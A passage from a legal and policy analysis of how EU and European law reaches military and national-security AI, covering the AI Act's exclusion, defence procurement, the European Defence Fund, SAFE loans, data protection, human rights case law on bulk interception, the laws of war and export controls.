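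Fine-tuning makes it less certain whether a general-purpose model counts as a military product, because the Court accepts that substantial modification can make a civilian product military. A model trained on military abbreviations is still a general writing tool. But if a contractor connects it to sensors and weapons and trains it to propose targets, a court could well regard the result as a new military product. The AI Act's measure of modification, a third of the original training compute, doesn't help here, because a contractor could turn a model into a weapon component with far less.

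The AI Act's exclusion and the armaments exception therefore sort the same products differently:

| Product | Military by its own characteristics? | Can the ministry use the armaments exception? | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software sold only to armies | Yes | Yes, if it also shows that a tender would endanger an essential security interest | No |
| Commercial image recognition, retrained on tanks and connected to a missile launcher | Probably, after substantial modification | Probably, with the same proof | Not to the missile system; the seller of the commercial version keeps its duties |
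| Public language model that officers use to plan operations | No | No | Not to the officers' use; the developer keeps its duties for the model |
| The same model, fine-tuned on military abbreviations | Probably not | Probably not | As above, but a contractor that does the fine-tuning usually has no duties for the model |

The AI Act and EU procurement law differ here because their exclusions are worded differently. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, "with or without modification". Under *InsTiimi*, military use does not exempt the purchase of an unmodified civilian product from procurement law. An army that buys an ordinary chatbot only for planning operations must therefore follow EU procurement rules, even though the AI Act does not cover that use.

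### A lawful tender for bad software

Procurement law protects competing companies and, indirectly, taxpayers. The defence directive allows a ministry to award a contract to the lowest bidder that meets its specifications, and the ministry writes the specifications. If they don't cover errors at night or in snow, the ministry can run a lawful tender and still buy software that mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles. A ministry that tests a product for two years and then buys it directly from the developer may break the law even if the product works well; the Agusta case did not depend on any allegation that the helicopters were unsafe.

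Under the directive, a company that wanted the contract can ask a court to review the award, and sometimes to cancel it, but neither a soldier who distrusts the system nor a person it misidentifies has standing to do so.

Tenders can still improve safety a little. A published specification lets rivals and journalists see what the ministry asked for, and a losing bidder has an incentive to point out if the winner's product fails the stated tests. Direct purchases under Article 346 remove both checks.

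### What contracts can do

The directive lets a ministry set contract terms that go well beyond price and delivery date. For an AI system, a useful contract might set maximum error rates for each type of terrain, give the ministry the right to test every update before installing it, and require the supplier to keep records of its training data and report failures that other customers find. Ministries could start from the updated model clauses for buying AI that a group of public buyers supported by the Commission published in March 2025. The clauses follow the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems on risk management, data, logs and human oversight, but they are voluntary and written for civilian authorities.

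What governments publish about actual purchases mostly concerns other things:

| Purchase | Value | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: first orders of loitering munitions from the start-ups Helsing and Stark Defence, February 2026 | More than €500 million together | Parliament's budget committee had to approve the orders and capped later ones |
| France: framework agreement with Mistral, December 2025 | Not published | Three years; the models run on French infrastructure |
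| NATO: Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, March 2025 | Not published | For NATO's operational command; NATO stressed that the purchase took only six months |

The German case has the most outside scrutiny, since the budget committee as a rule votes on every arms contract above €25 million. But the committee oversees spending, and its cap limits costs rather than errors. On the use of force, the public has Helsing's own description of its HX-2 drone, which keeps a human operator "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. That phrase covers both an operator who must approve each attack (in the loop) and one who watches and can intervene (on the loop).

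The directive exempts international organisations that buy under their own rules, so it did not cover NATO's purchase. Many of the armies that use Maven through NATO belong to EU member states.

The unpublished parts of these contracts may contain strict test requirements, and ministries have a strong interest in weapons that work. But a contract binds only its parties. If the ministry needs a system urgently and the supplier also wants a quick delivery, the ministry can waive a requirement and no one can stop them. A regulator under the AI Act can act even when the customer is satisfied.

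### What military certification can do

Gambula, the Lexify researcher, told Besliu that procurement and certification standards are in practice mandatory for defence systems. This claim is best supported for aircraft. Military aviation authorities certify that an aircraft can fly without undue danger to its crew and to people below, and they have long experience of checking software for this purpose. The usual method is to trace each function of the program to a written requirement and test it.

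This method works badly for software that learns from examples. An engineer can write down the requirement "do not mark ambulances as targets", but no line of code in a neural network corresponds to it, so the certifier has to rely on statistical tests. The results depend on which ambulances and weather conditions the test data include. An armed drone could have a certified flight control system and a target recogniser that only its manufacturer has tested. Airworthiness certification would not reveal the difference, because it covers whether the drone flies safely, not whether it identifies targets correctly.

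Land systems and office software have no equally strict tradition, and each member state decides what its own forces must certify.

### The European Defence Fund

The EU can influence the design of defence systems by funding them. The European Defence Fund pays for joint research and development by companies and institutes from several countries. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) gives the fund €9.45 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third for research and the rest for development. Projects normally need at least three organisations in three countries. They must comply with EU, national and international law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter would not bind most of these companies if they developed the same software with their own money.

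The Commission screens proposals for ethical problems before it signs a funding agreement. Applicants first assess their own projects. Commission staff, with independent experts, then examine more closely any proposals that raise serious issues. They can reject a proposal or add conditions for sensitive work to the funding agreement.

Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the disarmament group Article 36, reports that applicants to the fund have to state which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. For a system that supports human decisions, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision. They must also explain how the people affected will learn that AI was involved, which makes sense for a recruitment tool but is a strange requirement for an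 artillery computer. The guidelines also cover privacy, traceability, fairness and individual responsibility, and they continue to apply after deployment.

Much of this resembles the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. But a provider under the Act has to show test results for a finished system, while an applicant to the Fund describes what it intends to do with a system that does not yet exist.

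ENAAT (2025), a network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments a box-ticking exercise and says the process is opaque. It points out that the Commission excluded no companies from the 2021 call. But those exclusions fall under the EU's general financial rules, which deal with matters such as fraud and grave misconduct, so the figure does not show how many projects the ethics experts changed or turned down. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders cannot judge a screening whose results they never see. The regulation requires the Commission to make the ethics procedures as transparent as possible.

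### The bar on autonomous weapons

The Fund may not support lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans without the possibility of "meaningful human control" over how the weapons choose and attack their targets. A separate rule bars funding for products that international law prohibits.

Turek traces how the wording changed. The Commission's draft mentioned weapons without human control only in the preamble. Parliament put a bar into the articles, and its first version covered any lethal autonomous weapon without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final text is narrower in two ways:

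- It requires only the *possibility* of control. A drone that normally attacks by itself, but lets an operator take over, could qualify for funding. Whether the control is meaningful would depend on how much time and information the operator has, and a two-second warning on a screen showing forty drones would hardly count.
- It covers only strikes against humans. A munition that hunts radar stations without supervision seems to be allowed. A munition that hunts tanks is harder to place, because a tank has a crew. A strict reader would say that the weapon strikes humans, and a developer would say that it strikes vehicles.

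The rule also has exceptions for early warning systems and for "countermeasures for defensive purposes". The first is easy to accept, because a radar that detects missiles harms nobody. The second matters most for defensive systems that strike humans, such as an automatic gun that protects a base against attackers on foot. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles hardly needs an exception, because it does not strike humans. The regulation does not define defensive countermeasures, and an army could describe many weapons as defensive.

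Turek emphasises that all 27 governments voted for this text, including some that resist the phrase "meaningful human control" in international negotiations. She also infers that lawmakers thought existing international law insufficient, since they added a specific rule to the general one. But they may have added it only to win over members of Parliament who disliked spending EU money on weapons. Either way, a bar on funding restricts a government less than a ban, because it can still develop the same weapon with its own money. Turek recommends that Commission officials explain in international talks how they apply the test, which would be valuable because its application matters more than its wording.

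### Two projects, and where the Fund stops

Besliu describes two EU-funded AI projects. FaRADAI, an €18 million project that includes Hensoldt, concerns AI that can adapt to military settings where little data is available. EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project led by Indra, develops AI that helps automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks.

The bar on autonomous weapons is irrelevant to EU-GUARDIAN, which defends computers, and FaRADAI's technology is a method that engineers could build into many products. The ethics screening is more useful for these projects. A recogniser trained on few examples tends to make confident mistakes about things it has rarely seen, so it matters whether the funding agreement requires developers to measure those mistakes. For automated cyber defence, it matters which actions the software may take on its own. If it wrongly disconnected a hospital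 ship from its command network, the harm could be serious even though no weapon was involved.

The Fund's influence mostly ends with the project. The Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Besliu that the Fund is a research and development instrument that "does not go further than that". The regulation supports this, since it bars the Fund from paying for the production or use of weapons, gives the EU no ownership of the products the Fund helps to develop, and leaves exports to the member states. The rules that do apply after the project concern foreign control. A company that wants to transfer its research results to an owner outside the participating countries must notify the Commission first, and may have to pay the money back. No similar rule applies if the company leaves a safeguard out of the version it sells.

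Besliu contrasts this with the United States, where the defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office oversees AI from development to deployment. Gambula answers that the constitutional position and member states' sovereignty rule out such centralised oversight in the EU.

Member states could fill part of the gap. Before the Fund pays for a prototype or for testing, at least two states must declare that they intend to buy the product or use the technology, and the project must be based on common technical specifications that the states have agreed. These specifications could require measured error rates and complete records of the training data, and each state could then include the same requirements in its purchase contract. This would be voluntary and would not need a new law.

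### The SAFE loans

The EU's biggest defence instrument, Security Action for Europe (SAFE), offers member states up to €150 billion in loans to buy defence equipment. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), SAFE is part of a projected rise in defence investment of at least €800 billion over four years. The Council created SAFE in May 2025 under a treaty article on economic emergencies, which let it act without Parliament. Parliament challenged the use of that article before the Court the same year.

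AI is on SAFE's list of eligible products, in the same group as electronic warfare. Countries should normally buy jointly under SAFE, although they could buy alone during the first year. At least 65% of component costs must come from the EU, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. For AI and the other products in its group, the contractor must be free to change the design and replace components without permission from a foreign government or company.

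This last condition could affect which models contractors choose. A contractor whose planning tool relied on an American company's model, available only through that company's servers, would have trouble meeting it. A contractor running an open-weight model on its own computers would find it much easier. Being able to inspect and replace a model also makes it easier to correct, so the rule may incidentally improve safety. But it sets no accuracy standard, and a European model can be as unreliable as any other.

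The EU could have attached stricter conditions to its defence loans. Governments borrow voluntarily, so a testing requirement would not have raised the same objections as a law binding every army. But the Council wanted weapons quickly, and the governments writing the conditions would have had to meet them.

### Faster purchasing from 2026

The latest changes also favour speed. Heads of state and government called for simpler rules in March 2025, and the Commission proposed a defence package that June (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Omnibus V*, 2026). Ministers gave their final approval on 9 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Simplification*, 2026).

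EUbusiness' *Final green light to laws boosting EU defence industry* (2026) reports simpler applications to the European Defence Fund and more money for projects that involve small companies. The ethics screening and the bar on autonomous weapons are unchanged. Under Parliament's negotiating position, according to EPRS, the Fund would also have paid for testing in Ukraine, which has participated in the Fund since December 2025. Tests there could give AI developers realistic data, but could also raise difficult questions about the people recorded.

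The changes to the procurement directive affect AI more directly. Wolf Theiss' *EU defence procurement reform*, a law firm's note from before the final vote, sets out the figures:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for supplies and services | €443,000 | €900,000 |
| Threshold for building works | €5.54 million | €7 million |
| Longest framework agreement | 7 years | 10 years |

Under the new threshold, a ministry could buy €800,000 worth of software licences without following the directive's procedures. According to the Council of the EU text, general principles such as transparency and equal treatment would still apply, but they leave the ministry much more freedom. Small contracts are a common way to try out AI, and a successful trial often leads to a large order.

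AI can also change a great deal in ten years. A framework agreement signed in 2016 would predate the technique behind today's language models. Unless the agreement gives a ministry the right to test each new version, the ministry may end up with a system quite unlike the one it evaluated. The amended directive allows small contract changes without a new tender. The general procurement rules, on which it is modelled, set the limit for supplies and services at 10% of the original contract value. Because this limit covers only price, a cheap update can stay within it and still change a model's behaviour completely.

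Another temporary rule lets three or more member states buy identical off-the-shelf defence products together without publishing a notice. The ministries would still have to agree on what to buy, so a careful ministry could insist on tests that benefit the others. The new directive also adds a procedure for innovation partnerships, in which a buyer pays companies to develop a product in stages and can drop companies that perform badly. This is probably the most useful change for AI, because the ministry can measure errors at each stage.

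Member states still have to write these rules into national law, and Wolf Theiss expects them to do so in 2027 and 2028. EU legislators are still looking for ways to shorten development times. In June 2026 two parliamentary committees backed a further programme for fast, low-cost defence innovation, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026).

The Commission has also announced a full rewrite of the directive for the third quarter of 2026. Wolf Theiss expects the rewrite's main aim to be a clearer and narrower use of Article 346. Governments that have relied on the exception for decades will probably resist, and they can point out that a directive cannot take away a treaty right. The Commission can answer that it would only be writing down what the Court has required since the Agusta judgment. If the Commission succeeds, more military AI will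 go through tenders, and ministries will have to decide what to put in the written specifications.

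## Which other rules still apply to armed forces and intelligence services

Procurement law protects companies that lose a contract, and the Defence Fund's conditions bind only those that take its money. A person wrongly flagged by an intelligence service's software, or a soldier whose promotion depends on an algorithm, must rely on other laws. Most of these laws are older than modern AI and apply whatever tools a state uses, so they cover a system's effects much more than its design.

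### Data protection law

The GDPR and the 2016 directive on police data exclude national security, as Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog. The GDPR still applies to companies that intelligence services deal with, such as phone operators, data brokers and firms that train models on people's photographs.

Under the GDPR, a company that trains or runs an AI model on personal data needs a lawful ground for doing so, must use the data only for purposes compatible with those it was collected for, and must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. The company must also assess the risks in writing before risky processing, such as large-scale monitoring of public places. People can generally refuse to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that seriously affects them. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision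 if the recipient relies heavily on it. A company that scores travellers for a security service might therefore be making the decision in the legal sense, even if an officer signs the order.

National data protection authorities enforce these rules, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September 2024 the Dutch authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face recognition database from billions of photographs on the internet. Clearview said that it sold only to intelligence and investigative services outside the EU, but this did not exempt it from the fine. The company has no office in the EU, however, and earlier fines from other countries had not changed its behaviour.

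In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted that these authorities may order a company to erase an AI model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. If the company had already delivered a copy to an intelligence service, the order would probably not cover that copy.

It is less clear whether the GDPR excludes armies than whether it excludes intelligence services, because its preamble gives national security, but not defence, as an example of an activity outside its scope. This matters for software that recognises an enemy commander's face, because such software processes personal data. Some states have settled the question themselves. Dutch law, for example, extends the GDPR's rules to the armed forces but lets the defence minister exempt a deployment from them. The minister must then inform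 the data protection authority.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including every EU member, and has no national security exclusion. Individuals can bring cases before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's Court of Justice. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them for national security, but only if the interference has a clear legal basis and is necessary in a democratic society. A government therefore has to justify its security reasons to the court, whereas the AI Act does not apply at all to systems used only for national security.

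The European Court of Human Rights has taken this approach for decades. Its factsheet *Mass surveillance* describes an early judgment in which the court accepted a German surveillance law but added that secret surveillance of citizens is tolerable only where strictly necessary to protect democratic institutions.

Its most detailed rules come from two judgments of 25 May 2021 on bulk interception, in which a service copies the traffic on whole cables and searches it for threats that nobody has yet identified. *Big Brother Watch* concerned the United Kingdom. *Centrum för rättvisa* concerned Sweden, where a legal foundation feared that the state might be reading its emails. The court allowed bulk interception in principle, but required safeguards at every stage, from the first authorisation to the deletion of the material. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), it listed eight matters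 that national law must define clearly:

1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which a service may intercept a person's communications;
3. the procedure for authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for passing it to others;
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when the service must destroy the material;
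7. supervision by an independent authority;
8. independent review afterwards.

The United Kingdom and Sweden both lost cases at the European Court of Human Rights over their interception of communications. According to the headnote of *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the British system lacked independent authorisation. Warrant applications did not give the categories of search terms, and search terms linked to a particular person needed no prior approval. Sweden had independent authorisation and came closer to meeting the Court's requirements. The Court's press release on the Swedish case (European Court of Human Rights, 2021) lists three remaining defects: no clear rule on destroying intercepted material without personal data, no duty to consider people's privacy before sharing material with foreign partners, and no effective review afterwards.

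The eight points were written for a process in which analysts choose search terms, which the court calls selectors, and read whatever matches. None of them covers whether the search software works. The strictest rule concerns "strong" selectors, such as email addresses. The service must justify each one that points to an identifiable person and record the justification, and someone else in the service must check it before the selector is used.

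If a language model read everything on the cable and returned forty people whose messages resemble those of known terrorist recruiters, the forty names might escape the strictest rule on the judgment's wording, because the model used no strong selector. That would be strange, because the European Court of Human Rights was concerned with selectors as the point at which a service may target a particular person, and the model does the same thing one step later. A sensible supervisor would ask for a reason for each name before an analyst opened the messages, and the model's ranking would hardly be enough. The court has not yet had such a case.

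It is also unclear whether the law allows training a model on intercepted messages. Swedish law lets the National Defence Radio Establishment, the signals intelligence agency, intercept traffic to develop its technology, and the agency may read and store that traffic for this purpose even if it has nothing to do with foreign threats. The European Court of Human Rights did not object, reasoning that the authorities are not interested in the data the signals contain when they do this work. That is plausible for engineers who study how traffic moves through a network, but a language model learns from the content itself, so the court's reasoning does not easily extend to training one.

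The judgment requires services to keep detailed records at each stage so that the supervisor can check their work, a duty similar to the AI Act's requirement to keep logs. When a state sends intercepted material abroad, it must make sure that the recipient can store it securely and prevent abuse, and an independent body must control the transfers. It is unclear whether a model trained on intercepted material would itself count as such material.

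### Human rights judgments since 2021

In a later case, *Wieder and Guarnieri* (2023), two people living outside the United Kingdom complained about British interception, and the court found a violation. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* takes this to mean that states can no longer assume surveillance abroad has no legal consequences. People abroad have less protection under the AI Act, and Statewatch counts their exclusion among the law's main loopholes.

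Three judgments of 2026 concern secrecy and state employees:

- Vassileva (2026), in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, describes a law that let Bulgaria's secret services place undercover agents in organisations and liberal professions. The European Court of Human Rights (2026) examined the law in the abstract and found that it lacked minimum safeguards. The association did not have to prove that an agent had infiltrated it.
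- In *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026), the court found a violation because Bulgaria's national security agency refused to say whether it held information on a human rights group and a second applicant, and the law did not protect them enough against arbitrary processing.
- *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026) concerned "integrity testing" of state employees, for which Hungary could use secret intelligence gathering. The court criticised the indiscriminate way in which the authorities ordered the tests.

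*Green Alliance* matters most for AI, since people rarely learn that software has singled them out. An association could challenge a law that authorises AI surveillance without presenting a victim. This works less well if a service quietly starts using new software under a twenty-year-old general power, though the association could then argue that the power is too vague.

According to *National Security as Exception* (Duroy and Scheinin, 2026), the European Court of Human Rights has decided only one case on face recognition, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), and none on software that analyses video for suspicious behaviour. In *Glukhin* it found a violation but avoided the question of whether face recognition can be justified in general.

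Duroy and Scheinin think that the two 2021 judgments on bulk interception did serious damage. They argue that a proper proportionality test weighs the security a measure brings against the harm it does to people's privacy. The court left that assessment to national authorities and checked their procedures instead, so governments did not have to show that bulk interception works. Scheinin worked on SURVEILLE, an EU research project that in 2015 rated mass surveillance as at best moderately useful for detecting threats. They conclude that national security has become an exception to Article 8 in practice, at least for western European states, while the court examines Russia much more closely.

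The objection is strong where it concerns evidence, and it matters even more for AI, because a model's error rate would come up when judges asked what a measure achieves. If they ask only who authorised and supervised the search, a state can satisfy them with a system that is usually wrong. But the word "exception" is too strong. Britain and Sweden both had to defend their systems in detail, and both lost, whereas a real exception would have ended each case at the outset.

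Duroy and Scheinin find some hope in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russia required internet services to store all their users' communications, give the security services access and hand over the means to decrypt messages. The court held that access on this scale to the content of messages, without sufficient safeguards, impaired the very essence of the right to privacy. A government could therefore still argue that better safeguards would make the same access lawful. Duroy and Scheinin would forbid suspicionless surveillance of intimate matters and confidential relationships outright, whatever its benefits.

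The European Court of Human Rights has also changed its position on jurisdiction over combat. In 2021, in a case about the war in Georgia, it held that Russia's attacks during the active fighting were outside its jurisdiction, but in July 2025 it accepted jurisdiction over Russian attacks in Ukraine. A person wounded by another European army's targeting error abroad may now have a better chance of having their case heard, although the court based the Ukraine judgment partly on the exceptional scale of that war.

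States must obey the European Court of Human Rights' judgments against them, and a committee of their governments supervises compliance. The court cannot inspect software or take it out of service. The Swedish foundation Centrum för rättvisa applied to the court in July 2008 over Sweden's bulk interception of communications. It won in May 2021, and the court awarded it €52,625 for its costs.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

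The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the Convention, also wrote a treaty on AI and opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Parties must protect human rights, provide oversight and ensure accountability throughout the life of an AI system. These duties cover AI used by public authorities and by private companies acting for them.

The treaty treats national security and national defence differently. Under Article 3(2) of the text that the Council of Europe (2024) published, a party "shall not be required" to apply it to activities related to national security, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law. A government may therefore choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence from the treaty, with no such condition. The Council of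 Europe (2024) explains in its explanatory report that the drafters copied the wording from the organisation's founding statute of 1949, which excludes defence from its work. It adds that international law still covers military AI.

The treaty's explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, limits the security exemption in similar ways to recital 24 of the AI Act. The exemption applies only to the extent that an activity relates to national security, so the treaty still covers ordinary policing and the other uses of dual-use systems. Interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate.

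Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a blanket exemption, and says it is more concerning because private companies build so much AI. The article is right that "related to" is a loose phrase, looser than the AI Act's "exclusively". But it misquotes the clause as covering "national interests", when the treaty refers to national security interests, which are much narrower.

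As of October 2026, the treaty was not in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Ukraine. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state.

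The treaty's entry into force would change little for suppliers of security software. When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the rules to private companies through the AI Act. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems supplied exclusively for national security purposes, so a company that sells only to intelligence services would have no treaty duties under the Act.

### The law of armed conflict

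The law of armed conflict still applies to military systems that European AI law excludes, and it binds both states and individual soldiers. Commanders must direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, and must do everything feasible to check that a target is one of these. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties stay with people, so an officer who approves a strike from a software-generated list is still responsible for the strike. However, the law does not specify how long the officer must spend checking or how many errors in the list are too many.

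Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. All EU member states are parties to the protocol. This duty applies in peacetime and is the closest equivalent in military law to the AI Act's assessment of a product before sale.

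The article does not prescribe a method or require an independent reviewer, and states need not report their reviews or publish the results. Published counts have consistently found that around twenty or fewer of the protocol's 174 parties conduct reviews, including Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Others may review weapons without reporting it.

Reviewing an AI weapon is harder than reviewing a shell. A lawyer has to decide, among other things, whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that soldiers cannot direct it at a specific military target. For a shell, the answer depends largely on accuracy and blast radius, which stay the same from one shell to the next. For a drone that recognises vehicles by itself, the answer depends on the weather, the terrain and how many tractors or other civilian vehicles are in the area, and an update can change it. The sound approach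 is to approve the drone for stated conditions and review it again after each significant update, which takes testers and lawyers that small armies may not have.

It is also unclear which software needs a legal review. A missile's target-recognition software clearly does. A program that analyses drone footage and suggests buildings to bomb may be part of a "method of warfare", even though it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. A ministry that bought such a program as office software might never send it to the lawyers, although it could affect more strikes than any single missile.

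Any enforcement happens after the event. National military courts can try soldiers, and the International Criminal Court can try individuals for war crimes. Those crimes generally require intent and knowledge, so unintended harm from a badly tested system will rarely lead to a conviction. The state may owe compensation to another state, but civilians have no regulator to complain to.

### Export controls

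EU export controls regulate the sale of surveillance and military technology to foreign governments, which the AI Act does not regulate. Under Regulation (EU) 2021/821, companies need a licence from their national authority to export listed dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Sending software over the internet counts as an export. Arms exports fall under national law and the Council's 2008 common position.

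Software that is not on the list can still need a licence, for example if it is meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Article 5 adds a rule for cyber-surveillance items, which are designed to covertly monitor people or analyse data from information and telecommunications systems. If the authority tells an exporter that such an item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter that learns of this risk through its own checks must notify the authority. In its October 2024 guidelines, the Commission accepted that face recognition can count as a cyber-surveillance item when it is used to analyse stored video.

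These export controls depend on the buyer and the likely use. A licensing officer has no reason to ask whether a face recognition product is accurate, and a very accurate one may be more worrying to export. Most sales within the EU need no licence, so a German company can usually supply the French intelligence services without one. Software in the public domain is generally exempt, which should cover models that anyone can download.

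The outcome also depends on the national authority. In 2022 the Greek government admitted licensing exports by Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, while Greek journalists and politicians were finding Predator on their phones.

### What member states add

National law is the only place where a state can regulate its own intelligence services directly. Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany have some of the more developed systems:

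| | Sweden | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before interception | Foreign Intelligence Court | TIB, an independent review board | Independent Control Council, for foreign intelligence |
| Supervision | Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate | CTIVD, an oversight committee | Independent Control Council and a parliamentary panel |
| Rules that bear on AI | The inspectorate can examine search terms | Duties on data quality and models; no action against a person based only on automated analysis | The Constitutional Court said in 2020 that lawmakers may have to keep algorithms traceable for oversight |

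The Swedish law that the European Court of Human Rights examined in 2021 allows signals intelligence for eight purposes, such as monitoring external military threats, international terrorism and foreign espionage. The signals intelligence agency may not use it to investigate crimes. The statute therefore draws a fairly firm line between national security and policing, which the AI Act leaves to case law. The line is less firm in practice, because the agency must not intercept messages between two people in Sweden, but the government admitted that it cannot always separate them from foreign traffic at first.

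The Dutch intelligence services act of 2017 comes closest to a law on intelligence AI. It bans acting against a person solely because of an automated analysis, which resembles the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, and it lets the TIB stop an operation before it begins. Since July 2024, a temporary law has moved some of the control over operations against foreign hackers to the CTIVD, which can intervene during an operation. Both bodies review the use of powers and do not certify software, so a poor model could pass review if the operation was justified.

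States have written much less about military AI. *EPMwDC Case, Comparative, and Content analysis*, a report from Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania, gives the example of a start-up that wants to sell a device that detects cameras pointed at confidential screens, in one version for banks and another for the defence ministry. The bank version probably counts as high-risk under the AI Act. It needs assessments of its effects on employees' privacy and rights, and must also meet cybersecurity rules. For the military version, the report's checklist starts with invoking Article 2(3), followed by NATO's six principles for responsible AI, a NATO standard for exchanging data, and the security of the supply chain. The principles, which include reliability and reducing bias, are political commitments that no court or regulator enforces.

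In 2025 Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian civil society group, proposed that Slovenia fill the gap itself. EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025) sets out its four recommendations:

- a protocol that narrowly defines the use of AI for national security and separates it from criminal investigation;
- stricter rules for police and migration AI, especially biometric identification;
- a precise procedure for authorising face recognition on recorded footage, including what happens after a refusal;
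- a public register of all AI systems in the public sector, including national security, and a way to suspend a system at once if it violates fundamental rights.

The protocol is the most practical of these. It would need no change to EU law, and it would give a supplier or judge something to check a security claim against. A public register is harder to defend for intelligence services, because even a short entry could reveal to a foreign service which languages or platforms Slovenia monitors. A secret register that the parliamentary oversight committee could inspect would keep most of the benefit. Danes je nov dan also argues that states must respect proportionality when they use AI for national security. That is correct, but for excluded uses the duty normally comes from the Slovenian constitution and the European Convention, not from EU law.

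### Four uses compared

The table assumes that each use serves only military or national security purposes, so the AI Act does not apply. For border surveillance, this means watching a hostile neighbour's soldiers. The Act applies once border guards use the same software to find migrants, although Statewatch points out that the EU's own large migration and police databases are exempt until 2030.

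| | Targeting | Analysis of intercepted messages | Border surveillance for defence | Military personnel decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Rarely | Companies only | Rarely for the army; yes for border guards | Probably for office staff; unsettled for combat posts |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Yes, with disputes about attacks abroad | Yes, in most detail | Yes | Yes |
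| Council of Europe AI convention, once in force | No | Only if the state chooses | No | Probably not for soldiers |
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, with weapons review | Only where it supports attacks | Mainly in wartime | Hardly |
| Export controls | Exports only | Exports only | Exports only | Rarely |
| National rules | Weapons review procedures in some states | Approval and supervision of interception | Varies | Employment and military service law |
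| **Equivalent to the AI Act's duties** | | | | |
| Assessment before use | Partial: weapons review | **None** for the software | **None**, unless it guides weapons | Partial: data protection assessment, where the GDPR applies |
| Registration | **None** | **None** | **None** | **None** |
| Incident reporting | **None** to an outside regulator | **None** for wrong results | **None** | **None** for wrong results |
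| Prohibited practices | Banned weapons, but no ban specific to AI | **None** specific to AI | **None** specific to AI | Partial: limits on automated decisions, where the GDPR applies |

For weapons, being excluded from the AI Act makes less difference to assessment than it seems, because the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, much as a ministry reviews its own weapons. However, the Act requires providers to sign a declaration and keep their technical file for ten years, and a regulator can ask to see the file, whereas nobody outside the government has a right to see a weapons review.

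No other rule requires armed forces or intelligence services to register their AI systems, although proposals like the Slovenian one would. The Act registers police and migration systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot read, so a closed register is evidently workable for sensitive software.

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to a regulator, normally within 15 days, which would let the regulator warn other users of the same product. The nearest other rules cover different events. The GDPR gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach, meaning lost, altered or leaked data, so a model that confuses two people with the same name does not cause a breach. Military commanders must report violations of the law of war to their superiors, but a strike on the wrong house after a software error may not be a violation, and the report would stay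 within the army anyway. Two European armies that bought the same faulty recognition system have no comparable warning channel unless their contracts or an alliance provide one.

The Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A defence ministry that wanted to screen combat troops for signs of disloyalty could argue that the screening serves defence and so falls outside the Act. EU equality law would still forbid discrimination by sex, religion or ethnic origin, although it lets states exempt the armed forces from its rules on age and disability. A soldier who objected to the software itself would have to rely on Article 8 and on *Szelényi*, and would first have to find out that the ministry was using it.
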